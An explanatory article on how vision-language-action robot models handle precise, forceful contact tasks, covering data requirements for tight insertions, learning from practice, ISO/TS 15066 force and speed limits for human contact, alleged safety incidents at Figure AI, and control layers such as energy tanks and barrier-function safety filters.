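The human operators in Yang and colleagues' experiments collected 25 demonstrations an hour. At that pace, 305,000 demonstrations for one task with a clearance the width of a pencil would take about 12,000 hours, more than the 10,000 hours of data on which developers pretrained π0. The 29 million demonstrations for a 4 mm clearance would take over a million hours, more than twice the size of GEN-1's dataset.

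Reliability is expensive too. For a fixed clearance, the failure rate fell as a power law,

failure rate ∝ N^a,

with a = −0.72 at 10 mm and −0.35 at 5 mm. To cut failures tenfold, N has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/0.72), or about 25, at the wider clearance. At 5 mm the factor is 10^(1/0.35), or about 720. Going from 90 to 99 percent success would therefore take roughly 57,000 demonstrations at 10 mm and 220 million at 5 mm.

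### How far to trust the numbers

The largest figures are extrapolations. Xu and colleagues' examples of training sets contain 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, and by their fit, a network trained on 2,000 succeeds about half the time at 5 mm. Their estimate of 305,000 demonstrations for 90 percent success is about 150 times the size of the largest example. Each combination of clearance and dataset size also rests on a single training run. Results at five clearances show that the number of demonstrations needed rises steeply as clearance shrinks, but they don't prove a hard limit at 2.35 mm.

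In the Stanford trials on real robots, FACT inserted a USB connector in 47.5 percent of attempts after 100 demonstrations, though a USB port leaves a gap of well under a millimetre. If the fit's limit of 2.35 mm were taken literally, no amount of data would make that possible.

Several differences could explain this. The Stanford team started from a pretrained VLA, while Xu and colleagues used a much smaller network trained for the task. The real arm was soft, so the socket could guide the plug into line, much as Whitney's springy mount lets a hole guide a peg. The simulated task also varied more in peg size, hole size and hole position. The constants therefore describe one simulated system. The shape of the curve may carry over to others, with the last few millimetres requiring far more data than the first.

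The same formula fitted two tasks without insertion, stacking thin blocks and rolling a ball to a target, so it describes how much data accuracy requires in general, not the demands of contact specifically. The simulated robot had no force sensor, and nobody scored how hard it pushed. In the Stanford team's terms, the study covers precision failures but not force failures, such as stopping before a key is fully inserted. Reducing force failures might take less data, or more data might hardly help if the recordings don't include force.

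### Changing the robot instead

The most useful finding for engineers is that c depends on the whole system, so they can lower it without collecting more data. Xu and colleagues changed one thing at a time in the peg task:

| System | Limit c |
|---|---|
| Standard, with wrist camera | 2.35 mm |
| No wrist camera | 3.85 mm |
| Clearer demonstrations | 1.27 mm |
| Less variation in the task | 1.00 mm |

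Without the wrist camera, a clearance of 4 mm is only 0.15 mm above the limit, so even a very large number of demonstrations would help little at that clearance. Adding the camera costs far less than collecting the data it replaces.

More surprisingly, the robot learned better from clearer demonstrations, even though they came from a less skilful demonstrator. The standard demonstrator paused at the hole and corrected its alignment twice before pushing, and it succeeded about 98 percent of the time at 5 mm. The second demonstrator went straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the researchers discarded its failures and trained the robot on the rest.

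The reason is that the careful demonstrator did different things in situations that looked alike. With the peg at the rim, it sometimes adjusted and sometimes pushed, depending on which corrections it had already made. A network that receives only the current observation can't determine which action should come next. A memory of the last few seconds might solve this problem, and so might a force reading that shows whether the peg is touching the rim.

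But if Black and colleagues are right that models learn to recover by seeing mistakes in their training data, a robot trained on clean demonstrations may succeed more often but handle a jammed plug worse. Xu and colleagues measured only success, so their trials don't show whether this happens.

Reducing variation lowered the limit most, but it gives up part of what makes a VLA attractive. Factories have always achieved precision by holding the part in the same place every time. For a plug on an assembly line, a fixture that removes most of the variation is probably a better investment than another 10,000 hours of recordings. In a home, nobody can standardize the position of every socket and keyhole.

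### The dispute over scale

Some developers expect data to solve most of the remaining problems. Generalist AI said in 2025 that robotics was "no longer limited by data", and it expects each new generation of its models to master harder tasks, as happened with language models. Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π models, is also relying on broad data. π0.7's success with unfamiliar arms and with peeling vegetables supports this approach, because nobody had to collect data for each combination of robot and task.

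Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, argued in the September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that video of human hands won't produce dexterous robots, because dexterity depends on touch, which video doesn't record. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in August 2025 that robots have far too little data of any kind. Goldberg put the gap at 100,000 years, roughly the time a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. Goldberg proposed using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while they work.

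Developers can answer Goldberg partly with numbers. Half a million hours is 57 years of continuous recording, and at 10,000 hours a week Generalist AI would add another 59 years of data each year. If that pace stayed constant, reaching 100,000 years would take about 1,700 years. But an hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of manipulation, and GEN-1 reached 99 percent on some tasks with a tiny fraction of 100,000 years of data. A robot evidently doesn't need as much data as a language model to become useful at folding boxes.

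The evidence on Brooks's argument is mixed. Video without touch clearly helped with bottle caps and syringes in Zheng and colleagues' trials, and in the T-Rex experiments 100 hours of touch data helped less than such video did. The strict version of the argument, that such video can't teach contact at all, is therefore wrong. But T-Rex did best with both video and touch, and *Spark-0* shows a gain from touch with the number of hours held fixed. Developers have also started recording touch on a large scale, roughly as the argument implied they should.

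Xu and colleagues' work poses a harder problem for those who rely on scale, because it applies even to the right kind of data. If the amount of data needed rises as steeply on real robots as in their simulation, recording more demonstrations will never be a sensible way to get from 90 to 99.9 percent success on a tight fit. The strongest reply is that the leading companies no longer rely on demonstrations alone. GEN-1 used reinforcement learning, and *TORL-VLA* (2026) describes how Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections.

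### Practice on the robot

Xu and colleagues studied only imitation and list learning from practice as an open question. Practice provides data on the mistakes that neat demonstrations leave out. A robot that keeps landing a millimetre to the left of the socket collects many examples of that situation.

*TORL-VLA*, from the Chinese company Meituan and several universities, tests this on a contact-rich job in which a robot had to place a coffee cup in a tight holder inside a box, flip and lock a latch, and move an egg without breaking it. The developers first trained a VLA on demonstrations that included force readings from both fingertips. The VLA outputs a short sequence of movements and predicts the forces they should produce. They then froze this model and trained a much smaller network, through practice on the real robot, to correct those movements.

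During practice a person could take over when the robot got stuck or was about to fail. Those rescues create a problem for learning. Suppose the robot jams the cup against the rim, a person frees it, and the cup goes in. A standard algorithm sees that jamming was followed by success and may give the jam some of the credit. The developers added a second estimate of value, trained towards the target

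reward − penalty × m + (1 − m) × discounted value of what comes next.

Here m is 1 if a person took over just after the robot's action, and 0 otherwise. After a takeover, the last term disappears, leaving only the immediate reward and the penalty, so the robot learns that the jam was bad even though the cup went in.

In the final trials the robot worked alone, with 30 attempts for each entry:

| Version | Cup | Latch | Egg | Whole job |
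|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 18 | 15 | 20 | 12 |
| TA-VLA, rebuilt on π0.5 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 12 |
| ForceVLA, rebuilt on π0.5 | 21 | 20 | 22 | 15 |
| TORL-VLA before practice | 25 | 23 | 25 | 21 |
| RLT, another practice method | 26 | 25 | 25 | 23 |
| TORL-VLA after practice | 30 | 29 | 30 | 28 |

Practice raised complete successes from 21 to 28 out of 30, and the average time for a successful run fell from 192 to 165 seconds. With only 30 attempts, the true success rate after practice could be from about 79 to 98 percent, and the gain of five successes over RLT could partly be luck. All the trials used one box with one set of objects, so they show that practice can improve performance on a particular job but give little evidence of whether the skill carries over to another latch.

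The newest systems follow a similar plan. *ForceRFT* (2026) also freezes a force-aware VLA and learns corrections from wrist readings while each action chunk is under way, for inserting a plug, fitting a ring on a peg and wiping a whiteboard. In *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), a vision-language model first finds the part of the scene that matters, and a second network then practises contact only within that region, with force feedback and human help. *Semantics-to-Contact* reports higher success than strong alternatives on six contact-rich tasks. This division of labour fits Xu and colleagues' findings, because broad pretraining handles the variety of scenes and leaves a smaller, more uniform problem to learn through practice.

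Practice therefore looks like the most promising way to avoid needing so many demonstrations, although nobody has yet measured how much more practice is needed as the clearance shrinks. It also means that mistakes happen on a real robot pressing on real objects, rather than in a simulator or under a careful operator's control. *TORL-VLA* says that unrestricted exploration may be unsafe in contact-rich tasks, which is one reason a person stood ready to intervene.

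What the robot learns from practice depends on its reward. Before practice, TORL-VLA failed with the egg mainly because it grasped in slightly the wrong place. RLT failed just as often after practice, in five of 30 attempts, but in three of those it squeezed too hard and broke the egg.

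## What harm can a forceful robot do?

A robot that controls its force poorly might break an egg with a squeeze too weak to hurt a finger. The same poor control can injure someone if the robot is strong or is holding something sharp. The danger also depends on where the robot works, how hard its job requires it to push, and who is within reach.

### Where the robots work

Most working robots still don't use a VLA. In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) put the number of industrial robots at around 5 million, most of them built to repeat one job. They also cite a projection that makers will ship about 82,000 humanoids in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024.

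Robots controlled by learned models mostly pack, sort, carry and fold things. Figure AI, a Californian company whose humanoids run its own VLA, Helix, is one of the most visible developers. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports that the company's Figure 02 robot handled more than 90,000 components at a BMW factory. In a demonstration described in CzechCrunch's *Rozjel už čtyři miliardové firmy*, Figure's robots sorted 12,732 parcels in ten hours, while a human competitor sorted 12,924.

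Home robots are at an earlier stage. In September 2026, Figure said its newest robot, Figure 03, had completed 237 of 420 trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). The robot tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. Another company, 1X, sells a home robot, NEO, that works by itself roughly 60 to 70 percent of the time, according to Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*. A person wearing a headset controls it remotely the rest of the time.

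Developers generally report success and speed for these jobs, not force, but the weight of the objects gives a rough idea of the force involved. Lifting a half-kilogram towel takes about 5 N, and lifting a 5 kg parcel takes about 50 N. Figure 03 can carry 20 kg, a weight of almost 200 N. Household jobs tend to need less force than factory jobs, but they bring the robot closer to people. For example, a child can climb onto a bed while a robot is making it, whereas a warehouse can fence off a sorting line.

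Robots also make many movements. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended in 99 percent of them still makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of those mistakes will be harmless, such as a badly folded towel.

### From a failed task to an injury

Clamping deserves the most attention in contact-rich work. The robot pushes objects against tables, walls and sockets, so a hand in the wrong place is likely to be trapped instead of knocked aside. For example, if a person is holding a socket steady and a precision failure makes the robot miss it by a centimetre, the plug could land on the person's thumb while the arm keeps pushing towards its commanded position.

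A robot that moves to the right place can still trap someone if it uses too much force. For example, a robot closing a lid may meet resistance before the lid is shut because a finger is in the way. If its demonstrations included lids that stick, it may have learned to respond to resistance by pushing harder.

Impacts more often begin in free space, when the robot fails to notice a person or misjudges where they are. But a robot pushing on a stuck plug or drawer can also lunge into someone nearby if the object suddenly gives way.

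A tool or part in the robot's hand can turn a small error into an injury. A screwdriver that is slightly off-centre can slip out of the screw with the arm's full force behind it. Too little force is also dangerous. To hold a 1 kg pot between two fingers with a friction coefficient of 0.3, each finger must press with at least 16 N. At 10 N the pot slips and any hot contents spill.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish a brief spike in force at first touch from excessive force during steady contact, and note that either can damage the workpiece or the tool. A glass may crack because the robot's hand made contact too fast, or because it kept squeezing after it had a secure grip.

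The robot can damage itself in the same ways, and the damage may later endanger people. Suppose a jammed part overloads the wrist sensor, which from then on reads 20 N too low. A robot set to stop at 100 N will press with 120 N, and the error may go unnoticed until the next calibration.

Some harm appears only after the robot has finished, and it may affect someone who was never near the robot. If the hand stops before a power connector is fully seated, the connector may look fine and even work. But a poor contact can have a resistance of 0.1 ohm instead of 0.001 ohm. At 10 amperes, it then produces 10 watts of heat instead of 0.1 (current squared times resistance), in a space small enough for the plastic to melt. This is a force failure, but a precision failure that bends a pin can have a similar result.

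### How much force a person may receive

The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for industrial robots that work within reach of people. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains that ISO moved the limits unchanged into an annex of its 2025 robot safety standard, ISO 10218-2. The annex is only guidance, but Robotiq, which makes robot grippers, says the industry uses it as a benchmark.

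The limits are based on pain thresholds, which researchers at the University of Mainz measured by pressing on 29 places on the bodies of 100 adults. Pain usually begins well before injury, so the limits leave a margin. But the volunteers were all healthy, and the same force might injure a small child or a frail person. Zanella and colleagues say it would be hard to set an injury threshold instead, because data on mild injuries in living people are largely missing.

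Each part of the body has a limit on force and a limit on pressure, which is force divided by contact area. The machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions explains that the force limit usually matters for broad contact, such as a padded robot arm against a shoulder, and the pressure limit for edges and corners.

The limits also depend on whether the body part can move away. In clamping contact, the robot traps the body part against something else. In transient contact, the body part can recoil, and the contact lasts less than half a second. People tolerate brief forces better, so the limits for transient contact are at least twice as high. For the hand, the limit is 140 N in clamping contact and 280 N in transient contact.

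The standard's wording leaves some cases unclear. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment*, a 2022 analysis of these definitions, notes that one passage classifies contact by whether the body part can move, while another also considers how long the force lasts. A brief blow to a trapped hand could therefore count as either type, which changes the permitted force by a factor of two.

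### How fast the robot may move

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers picture a collision between two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass m_R and moves at speed v. The body part has an effective mass m_H and is at rest, and its soft tissue is a spring of stiffness k. As the tissue compresses, the robot slows and the body part speeds up, until both move at the same speed. At that moment the force is greatest, and the energy stored in the tissue is

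½·μ·v², where 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H.

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. Setting this equal to the spring energy F²/(2k) gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F/√(kμ).

The standard estimates a robot's effective mass as its payload plus half the mass of its moving parts. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) applies this to the UR10e, a common industrial arm with about 30 kg of moving parts. Without a payload, the arm's effective mass is 15 kg.

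For a hand, the standard gives an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m. The reduced mass is 1/(1/15 + 1/0.6) = 0.577 kg. If the hand is free to recoil, the arm may hit it at up to 280/√(75,000 × 0.577), or 1.35 m/s. The chest is softer, at 25 N/mm, but its effective mass is 40 kg, which raises the reduced mass to 10.9 kg. The speed limit is then 280/√(25,000 × 10.9), or 0.54 m/s.

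A trapped body part can't recoil, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating its mass as infinite. The reduced mass is then the robot's 15 kg. With the lower force limit of 140 N, the permitted speed is 0.13 m/s for the hand and 0.23 m/s for the chest.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023) list the standard's values for twelve body regions in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*. Here are five of them, with the speeds that the formula gives for the same 15 kg:

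| Body region | Clamping force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Top speed if free to recoil | Top speed if trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.20 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.54 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.67 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
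| Lower leg | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.30 m/s | 0.14 m/s |

A free hand has the highest permitted contact speed in the table because it is light and moves out of the way. Trapping the hand lowers that speed by a factor of ten. This is a problem for contact-rich tasks, where a person's hands are the body part most likely to be near the work and there is nearly always a surface to trap them against. The lower leg has a low limit even when nothing is behind it, because a standing person can't easily pull a leg away. The standard therefore treats the leg as having the mass of the whole body.

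These speeds are estimates. Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions with three robots, some of them with padded covers. In some cases the force stayed within the limit at up to four times the speed the formula allows. But the formula can also allow speeds that are too high. Zanella and colleagues note that an arm's effective mass depends on its posture and the direction of the blow, and that in some postures it is greater than the standard's estimate.

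### A slow robot can still crush

The speed formula describes a robot that coasts into a person. A position-controlled arm keeps pushing after contact, so the force can pass the limit even if the robot was moving slowly.

An arm moving at 0.05 m/s is well below the 0.13 m/s permitted for a trapped hand, and by the formula, the collision alone produces about 53 N. If the arm's stiffness is 50 N/mm and the hand's is 75 N/mm, their combined stiffness is 30 N/mm. The steady force therefore reaches 140 N once the commanded position is 4.7 mm past the point of contact, which takes less than a tenth of a second at this speed.

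A VLA may not react in time to protect a trapped hand. If the robot executes eight commands before the model receives a new image, the arm travels the 27 mm calculated earlier and presses on the hand with about 800 N, unless something else stops it. An arm with a stiffness of 0.5 N/mm would press with only about 13 N over the same distance. For a trapped hand, the arm's stiffness can therefore matter much more than its speed.

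A soft arm is more dangerous when a stuck part comes loose. In the earlier example of a plug that needs 30 N, the soft arm stores 0.9 joules. If 3 kg of the arm carried all of that energy into a hand resting against a wall, the peak force would be √(2 × 75,000 × 0.9), or about 370 N. That exceeds even the higher limit for brief contact, although the robot never pushed with more than 30 N. The peak force on a hand free to recoil would be about 150 N, which is within that limit.

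Humanoids can also fall over, for instance when a drawer they are pulling suddenly opens. Figure 03 weighs 61 kg and is 1.73 m tall. If its centre of mass is about 0.9 m above the floor, a fall releases more than 500 joules. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but a chest absorbs only 1.6 joules by the time the force on it reaches the 280 N limit. Limiting the force of the arms does little to reduce this hazard.

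### When the job needs more force than a person may receive

Many contact-rich tasks need forces well below the limits. Yang and colleagues' robot wiped a whiteboard with 4 N, and even a plug that needs 30 N takes far less than the 140 N allowed on a trapped hand. For such tasks, an engineer can cap the force at a level that is enough for the work and unlikely to hurt anyone through broad contact.

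The conflict arises with stiff connectors, tight press fits and heavy loads. Svarny and colleagues tested two of the safety presets on their UR10e, one allowing up to 120 N at the tool and the other up to 250 N. If pressing in a part takes 200 N, the robot needs the 250 N preset, which would let it press on a trapped hand with almost twice the permitted force. Even the 120 N preset exceeds the clamping limits of 110 N for the abdomen and 65 N for the face.

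No single force limit solves this problem, because a limit low enough to be safe for a person's face is too low for the robot to do its job. A force of 200 N may be right for a bearing but far too much for a finger, and the robot's sensors might register the same reading in both cases.

If Figure 03 set a 20 kg box down on someone's hand, the box's weight would press on it with 196 N, without any push from the motors. A load also makes collisions worse. Carrying its maximum payload of 12.5 kg raises the UR10e's effective mass from 15 to 27.5 kg and lowers its speed limit for a trapped hand from 0.13 to 0.10 m/s.

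Such low speeds reduce a robot's commercial value. Figure's robots averaged one parcel every 2.8 seconds in the sorting demonstration. In that time, an arm limited to 0.13 m/s moves 37 cm, hardly enough to pick up a parcel and put it down somewhere else. Lighter arms may move faster, but a company still has a strong reason to show that nobody's hand can be trapped, because the higher limits would then apply.

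### Why sharp and hot tools escape the force limits

A force limit protects people only if the contact is broad enough. According to Zanella and colleagues, the standard's force values generally assume a contact area of no more than 1 cm², and the permitted force falls in proportion to the area. The tip of a flat screwdriver might measure 1 mm by 5 mm, or 0.05 cm². The 140 N allowed on a trapped hand would then drop to 7 N, too little to drive many screws.

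Force is almost meaningless as a measure of safety when a robot holds a needle. Zanella and colleagues associate sharp pain from a needle with pressures above 1,000 N/cm². A tip of 1 mm² reaches that pressure at 10 N, so a robot could stab someone while staying far below every force limit in the table.

Even a well-chosen force limit won't make a knife much safer, because the force that cuts a carrot also cuts a finger. An arm that is safe holding a sponge may therefore be dangerous holding a knife at the same force. This is one reason ISO's 2025 revision no longer treats a robot as "collaborative" in itself. An integrator has to assess the whole application, including the tool and the objects the robot handles.

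Burns don't depend on force. A soldering iron burns skin at the lightest touch, and hot coffee can scald someone the robot never touches. The scope statement published by ISO (2025) also excludes hazards from loads such as molten metal and acids, as well as consumer products and places open to the public, so anyone who applies these limits in a home is using industrial limits outside their stated scope.

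### Incidents and allegations

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, has made the most serious public allegations about a company that uses a VLA. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he sued Figure in federal court in California on November 21, 2025, alleging that it dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

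The blog post *'Skull-Cracking Force'* summarizes Gruendel's complaint. He alleges that in impact tests the Figure 02 robot produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain, and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. He alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash about 6 mm deep and narrowly missing an employee. Another robot allegedly came within two feet of kicking a person in the head. Gruendel also says that Figure removed or weakened safety features, and that it had no proper system for reporting incidents when he joined in 2024.

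Figure denies the allegations. As Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, the company says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will disprove his claims in court. In early December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that no court had tested the claims at trial. The OECD's AI incident monitor also lists the case, as *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), but that entry is based only on the same allegations.

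If the impact figures are right, they show how much force the robot's body could produce, whatever software controlled it. Twenty times the standard's 130 N limit for the skull would be 2,600 N, although press accounts don't make clear which pain threshold Gruendel meant. They also don't establish whether Helix was controlling the robot when it hit the refrigerator, so the incident can't be counted as a VLA failure. Figure has since scrapped most of its Figure 02 robots, and the model that succeeded them has soft coverings.

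Industrial robots without VLAs have killed people. Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) reports that in the early 1980s a Michigan jury awarded $10 million over the death of a car factory worker after a robotic system malfunctioned. VLAs didn't exist until four decades later, and the case doesn't show how often a learned model would cause such an accident.

The clearest documented cases of VLAs using too much force are laboratory mishaps, such as the three broken eggs in the *TORL-VLA* trials and the robot at Stanford that kept pushing on a key that was already fully inserted. In those cases the researchers knew which model was in control and what it did. There is too little public data from outside the laboratory to estimate an injury rate. Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that Figure has published few deployment numbers and that nobody has independently tested its home demonstrations.

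A short list of known incidents is weak evidence that these robots are safe. Near misses on private premises may become public only when someone sues. Even a publicized accident may be hard to attribute. With a robot like NEO, which a remote operator can control, investigators would first have to find out whether the model or the operator was moving the arm.

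## What can limit the force when the model is wrong?

A VLA will sometimes command a motion that presses too hard, so engineers put a separate layer of hardware or software between the model and the motors. This layer only has to keep force, speed or energy within set limits, whatever the model commands, so it doesn't need the skill to do the task itself, such as inserting a plug.

Zhang and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as three layers that plan, parameterize and enforce. The model interprets the instruction and chooses an approach. A middle layer turns that plan into numbers a controller can use, such as a target position, a stiffness and a force limit. A fast low-level layer carries out the motion and enforces the limit. When a robot mistakes a cup for part of the table it is wiping, only this last layer limits how hard the hand pushes on the cup.

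*CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose three parts run at different speeds. About once a second, a general vision-language model uses the images, the instruction and the force readings to suggest a stiffness. The VLA outputs motions about three times a second. The controller reads the force sensor 1,000 times a second, so it can react long before either of the large models.

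### Soft arms and simple caps

Springs, padding and soft wrist mounts limit force without needing a computer to respond. Impedance control imitates their softness in software, and the controller can change the stiffness during a task.

The controller in *CompliantVLA-adaptor* multiplies the suggested stiffness by a factor between 0.2 and 1, and lowers that factor when the measured force gets too high. If an arm with a stiffness of 1 N/mm has a target 40 mm inside a wall, it presses with 40 N, and the lowest factor reduces that to 8 N. But softening the arm does not cap the force, because if the VLA moves the target to 200 mm inside the wall, the softened arm presses with 40 N again. An engineer can cap the force by never letting the target get more than a set distance ahead of the hand. For a limit of 30 N at 1 N/mm, that distance is 30 mm.

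Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested their adaptive controller with three VLAs on eight simulated tasks, including inserting a peg and closing a drawer. They stopped a trial and counted it as failed if the force exceeded 30 N three times in a row. The average success rate was 9.86 percent with the models' usual controllers and 17.29 percent with the adaptive one. Its softness clearly helped, and the remaining failures came mostly from slips and small misalignments rather than excessive force. But the robot still failed in more than four of five trials, which is too often to be useful.

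Caps on motor torque are simple and hard for a model to bypass, but the same torque produces different forces in different postures. A joint limited to 30 N·m can push with 50 N at a point 0.6 m from the joint, but with 150 N at 0.2 m. The cap also has to leave enough torque to hold up the arm and its load. Speed caps limit the energy of an impact, but not the force of an arm that keeps pushing.

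Ideally, the limits would change with the situation, for instance dropping when a face is near. Zanella and colleagues note that most industrial sites have no system that can reliably recognize which part of the body is at risk. Engineers at these sites therefore set the limits for the worst case, so the robot always works slowly, even though the worst-case contact may never happen.

### A budget of energy

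An energy tank is a counter in the control software that tracks how much energy the robot may still release. In *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023), the count falls whenever the controller does work on the robot, and the software disconnects the controller when the count reaches zero. Work is force times distance, so pushing with 30 N over 10 mm uses 0.3 joules.

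The method works with any controller, including a learned one, and needs no model of the object the robot is touching. Its original purpose was to guarantee passivity, which means the controlled robot can't generate unlimited energy. A passive robot stays stable in contact with any object that is also passive. Zanella and colleagues warn that engineers often confuse passivity with safety. A robot with an energy budget of 1,000 joules is passive because that budget is finite, but it could still kill someone.

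An energy budget small enough to protect people may be too small for the task. By the standard's values, a trapped hand reaches its limit of 140 N when its tissue has absorbed 0.13 joules. A robot that has to push a plug 10 mm against 30 N of friction would use that much energy before the plug was halfway in. Some designs refill the tank with energy the damper absorbs, which lets a long task continue, but then the starting amount no longer limits the total energy the robot can release.

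The rate of energy release also matters, because one joule is a gentle push when released over a second but a blow when released in ten milliseconds. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) therefore equips the tank around a learned policy with a limit on energy flow. *Design of an Energy-Aware Cartesian Impedance Controller for Collaborative Disassembly* (2023) also limits both the energy and how fast it flows, although this reduces the controller's performance.

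Even with both limits, a tank controls force only indirectly. The 0.13 joules that produce 140 N on soft tissue produce 280 N on a surface four times as stiff. Once a trapped hand has stopped the arm, the arm does no work, so it can keep pressing without using any more of the energy budget.

### Slowing down before the limit

A control barrier function is a formula, h(x), for the safety margin that remains when the robot is in state x. The robot is within its limits as long as h(x) ≥ 0. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the distance to a boundary just short of a wall. The software then requires

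dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is how fast the margin is changing and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but no faster than α times what is left of it. With α at 10 per second, a hand 50 mm from the boundary may approach at up to 500 mm/s, and a hand 5 mm away at only 50 mm/s. If the condition holds at every moment, the hand can get ever closer to the boundary but never cross it.

A safety filter checks each command from the model against this condition. It leaves a command unchanged if it meets the condition and otherwise replaces it with the closest command that does. The filter changes commands only near the limit, so the model controls the robot for most of the task.

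The same method can limit force. Suppose a robot is already pressing on a surface, slowly enough to ignore inertia. Let F be the force, F_max the limit, K the combined stiffness of arm and object, and v the speed at which the commanded position moves further in. The force then rises at a rate of K·v. With a margin of h = F_max − F, the condition becomes

v ≤ α·(F_max − F)/K.

For a limit of 30 N and an α of 10 per second, the filter allows these speeds:

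| Force now | Top speed at 50 N/mm | Top speed at 0.5 N/mm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 N, just touching | 6 mm/s | 600 mm/s |
| 10 N | 4 mm/s | 400 mm/s |
| 25 N | 1 mm/s | 100 mm/s |
| 30 N | 0 | 0 |
| 35 N | Back off at 1 mm/s | Back off at 100 mm/s |

The soft arm can move 100 times as fast under the same limit, so a barrier function works best when the robot is also compliant. *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses one to limit the contact force of a soft manipulator, a favourable case because the force builds up slowly.

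The filter also needs good values for F and K. Suppose the true stiffness is 50 N/mm, but the engineer assumed 5 N/mm. At a contact force of 10 N, the filter then allows 40 mm/s instead of 4 mm/s. If the next force reading arrives 20 milliseconds later, the commanded position has moved 0.8 mm and the force has reached 50 N, well over the limit. With the correct stiffness, the force would have reached 14 N.

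*Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions* (2026) assumes that the robot can measure the contact force, for example with a wrist sensor. A filter that relies on a wrist sensor can't limit the force of contact elsewhere on the arm.

### The moment of touch

The formula in the table applies only after contact has begun. In free air the force is zero at any speed, so the margin isn't shrinking and the filter doesn't limit the hand's speed. When the hand touches a stiff surface, the permitted speed suddenly drops to 6 mm/s. An arm travelling at 200 mm/s can't slow down that quickly. If 3 kg of the arm are moving, the impact produces about 77 N at a stiffness of 50 N/mm, even if the motors stop pushing at once.

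This is a simple case of a general problem that Zhang and colleagues describe. A barrier function is a certificate for one set of equations. Those equations change when contact switches between free motion, sticking and sliding, so a single smooth certificate often becomes invalid. Engineers may need a separate certificate for each contact mode, and a hand with several fingers can have hundreds of modes.

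The arm's momentum also makes force hard to limit. Motors control acceleration, while force depends on position, so a filter that checks only the current force reacts too late. The filter has to calculate how far the arm will travel before it can stop. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) says that uncertain friction also makes exact contact constraints hard to write down, and recommends energy tanks as a complement.

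A robot could avoid the jump by moving at 6 mm/s whenever a surface might be near, but it would then need about 17 seconds to cover the last 10 cm. To go faster without the jump, it has to locate the surfaces, which makes the force limit depend on the cameras.

### Checking ahead

Predictive filters account for momentum by calculating a command's outcome before the robot executes it. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) describes one built around a fast planner that always has a safe stop ready. The planner checks whether the robot could carry out the next part of the proposed motion and still stop before hitting a person. If so, the motion goes ahead; otherwise, the robot carries out the last stop that passed the check.

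This gives a strong guarantee, but only by preventing contact. *SARA shield*, from *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), allows contact with people and limits its energy. It predicts whether the robot could trap a body part and permits considerably more energy when the person is free to move away. In collision tests with a pendulum, the measured energy stayed below the permitted amount for every mass tested.

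*SARA shield* needs only a cautious estimate of where a person could be, but predicting the force on a plug requires the shape of the socket, the friction and the exact misalignment, which the robot doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues note that filters that do most of their calculation in advance are fast but depend on an accurate model, while filters that do it during the task are more adaptable but slower. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that a correct intervention can be useless if it arrives a few milliseconds late. They list a unified architecture for safety during operation among the field's open problems.

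### AEGIS and collisions

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS as the first system to combine barrier functions with a VLA. A vision-language model uses the instruction and an image of the scene to identify the object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. An object detector finds the carton in the image, and depth cameras provide its position and shape. The software encloses the carton in one ellipsoid and the robot's hand in another, and uses the gap between them as the margin h. Checking a command takes about 0.36 milliseconds, so the filter hardly slows the robot.

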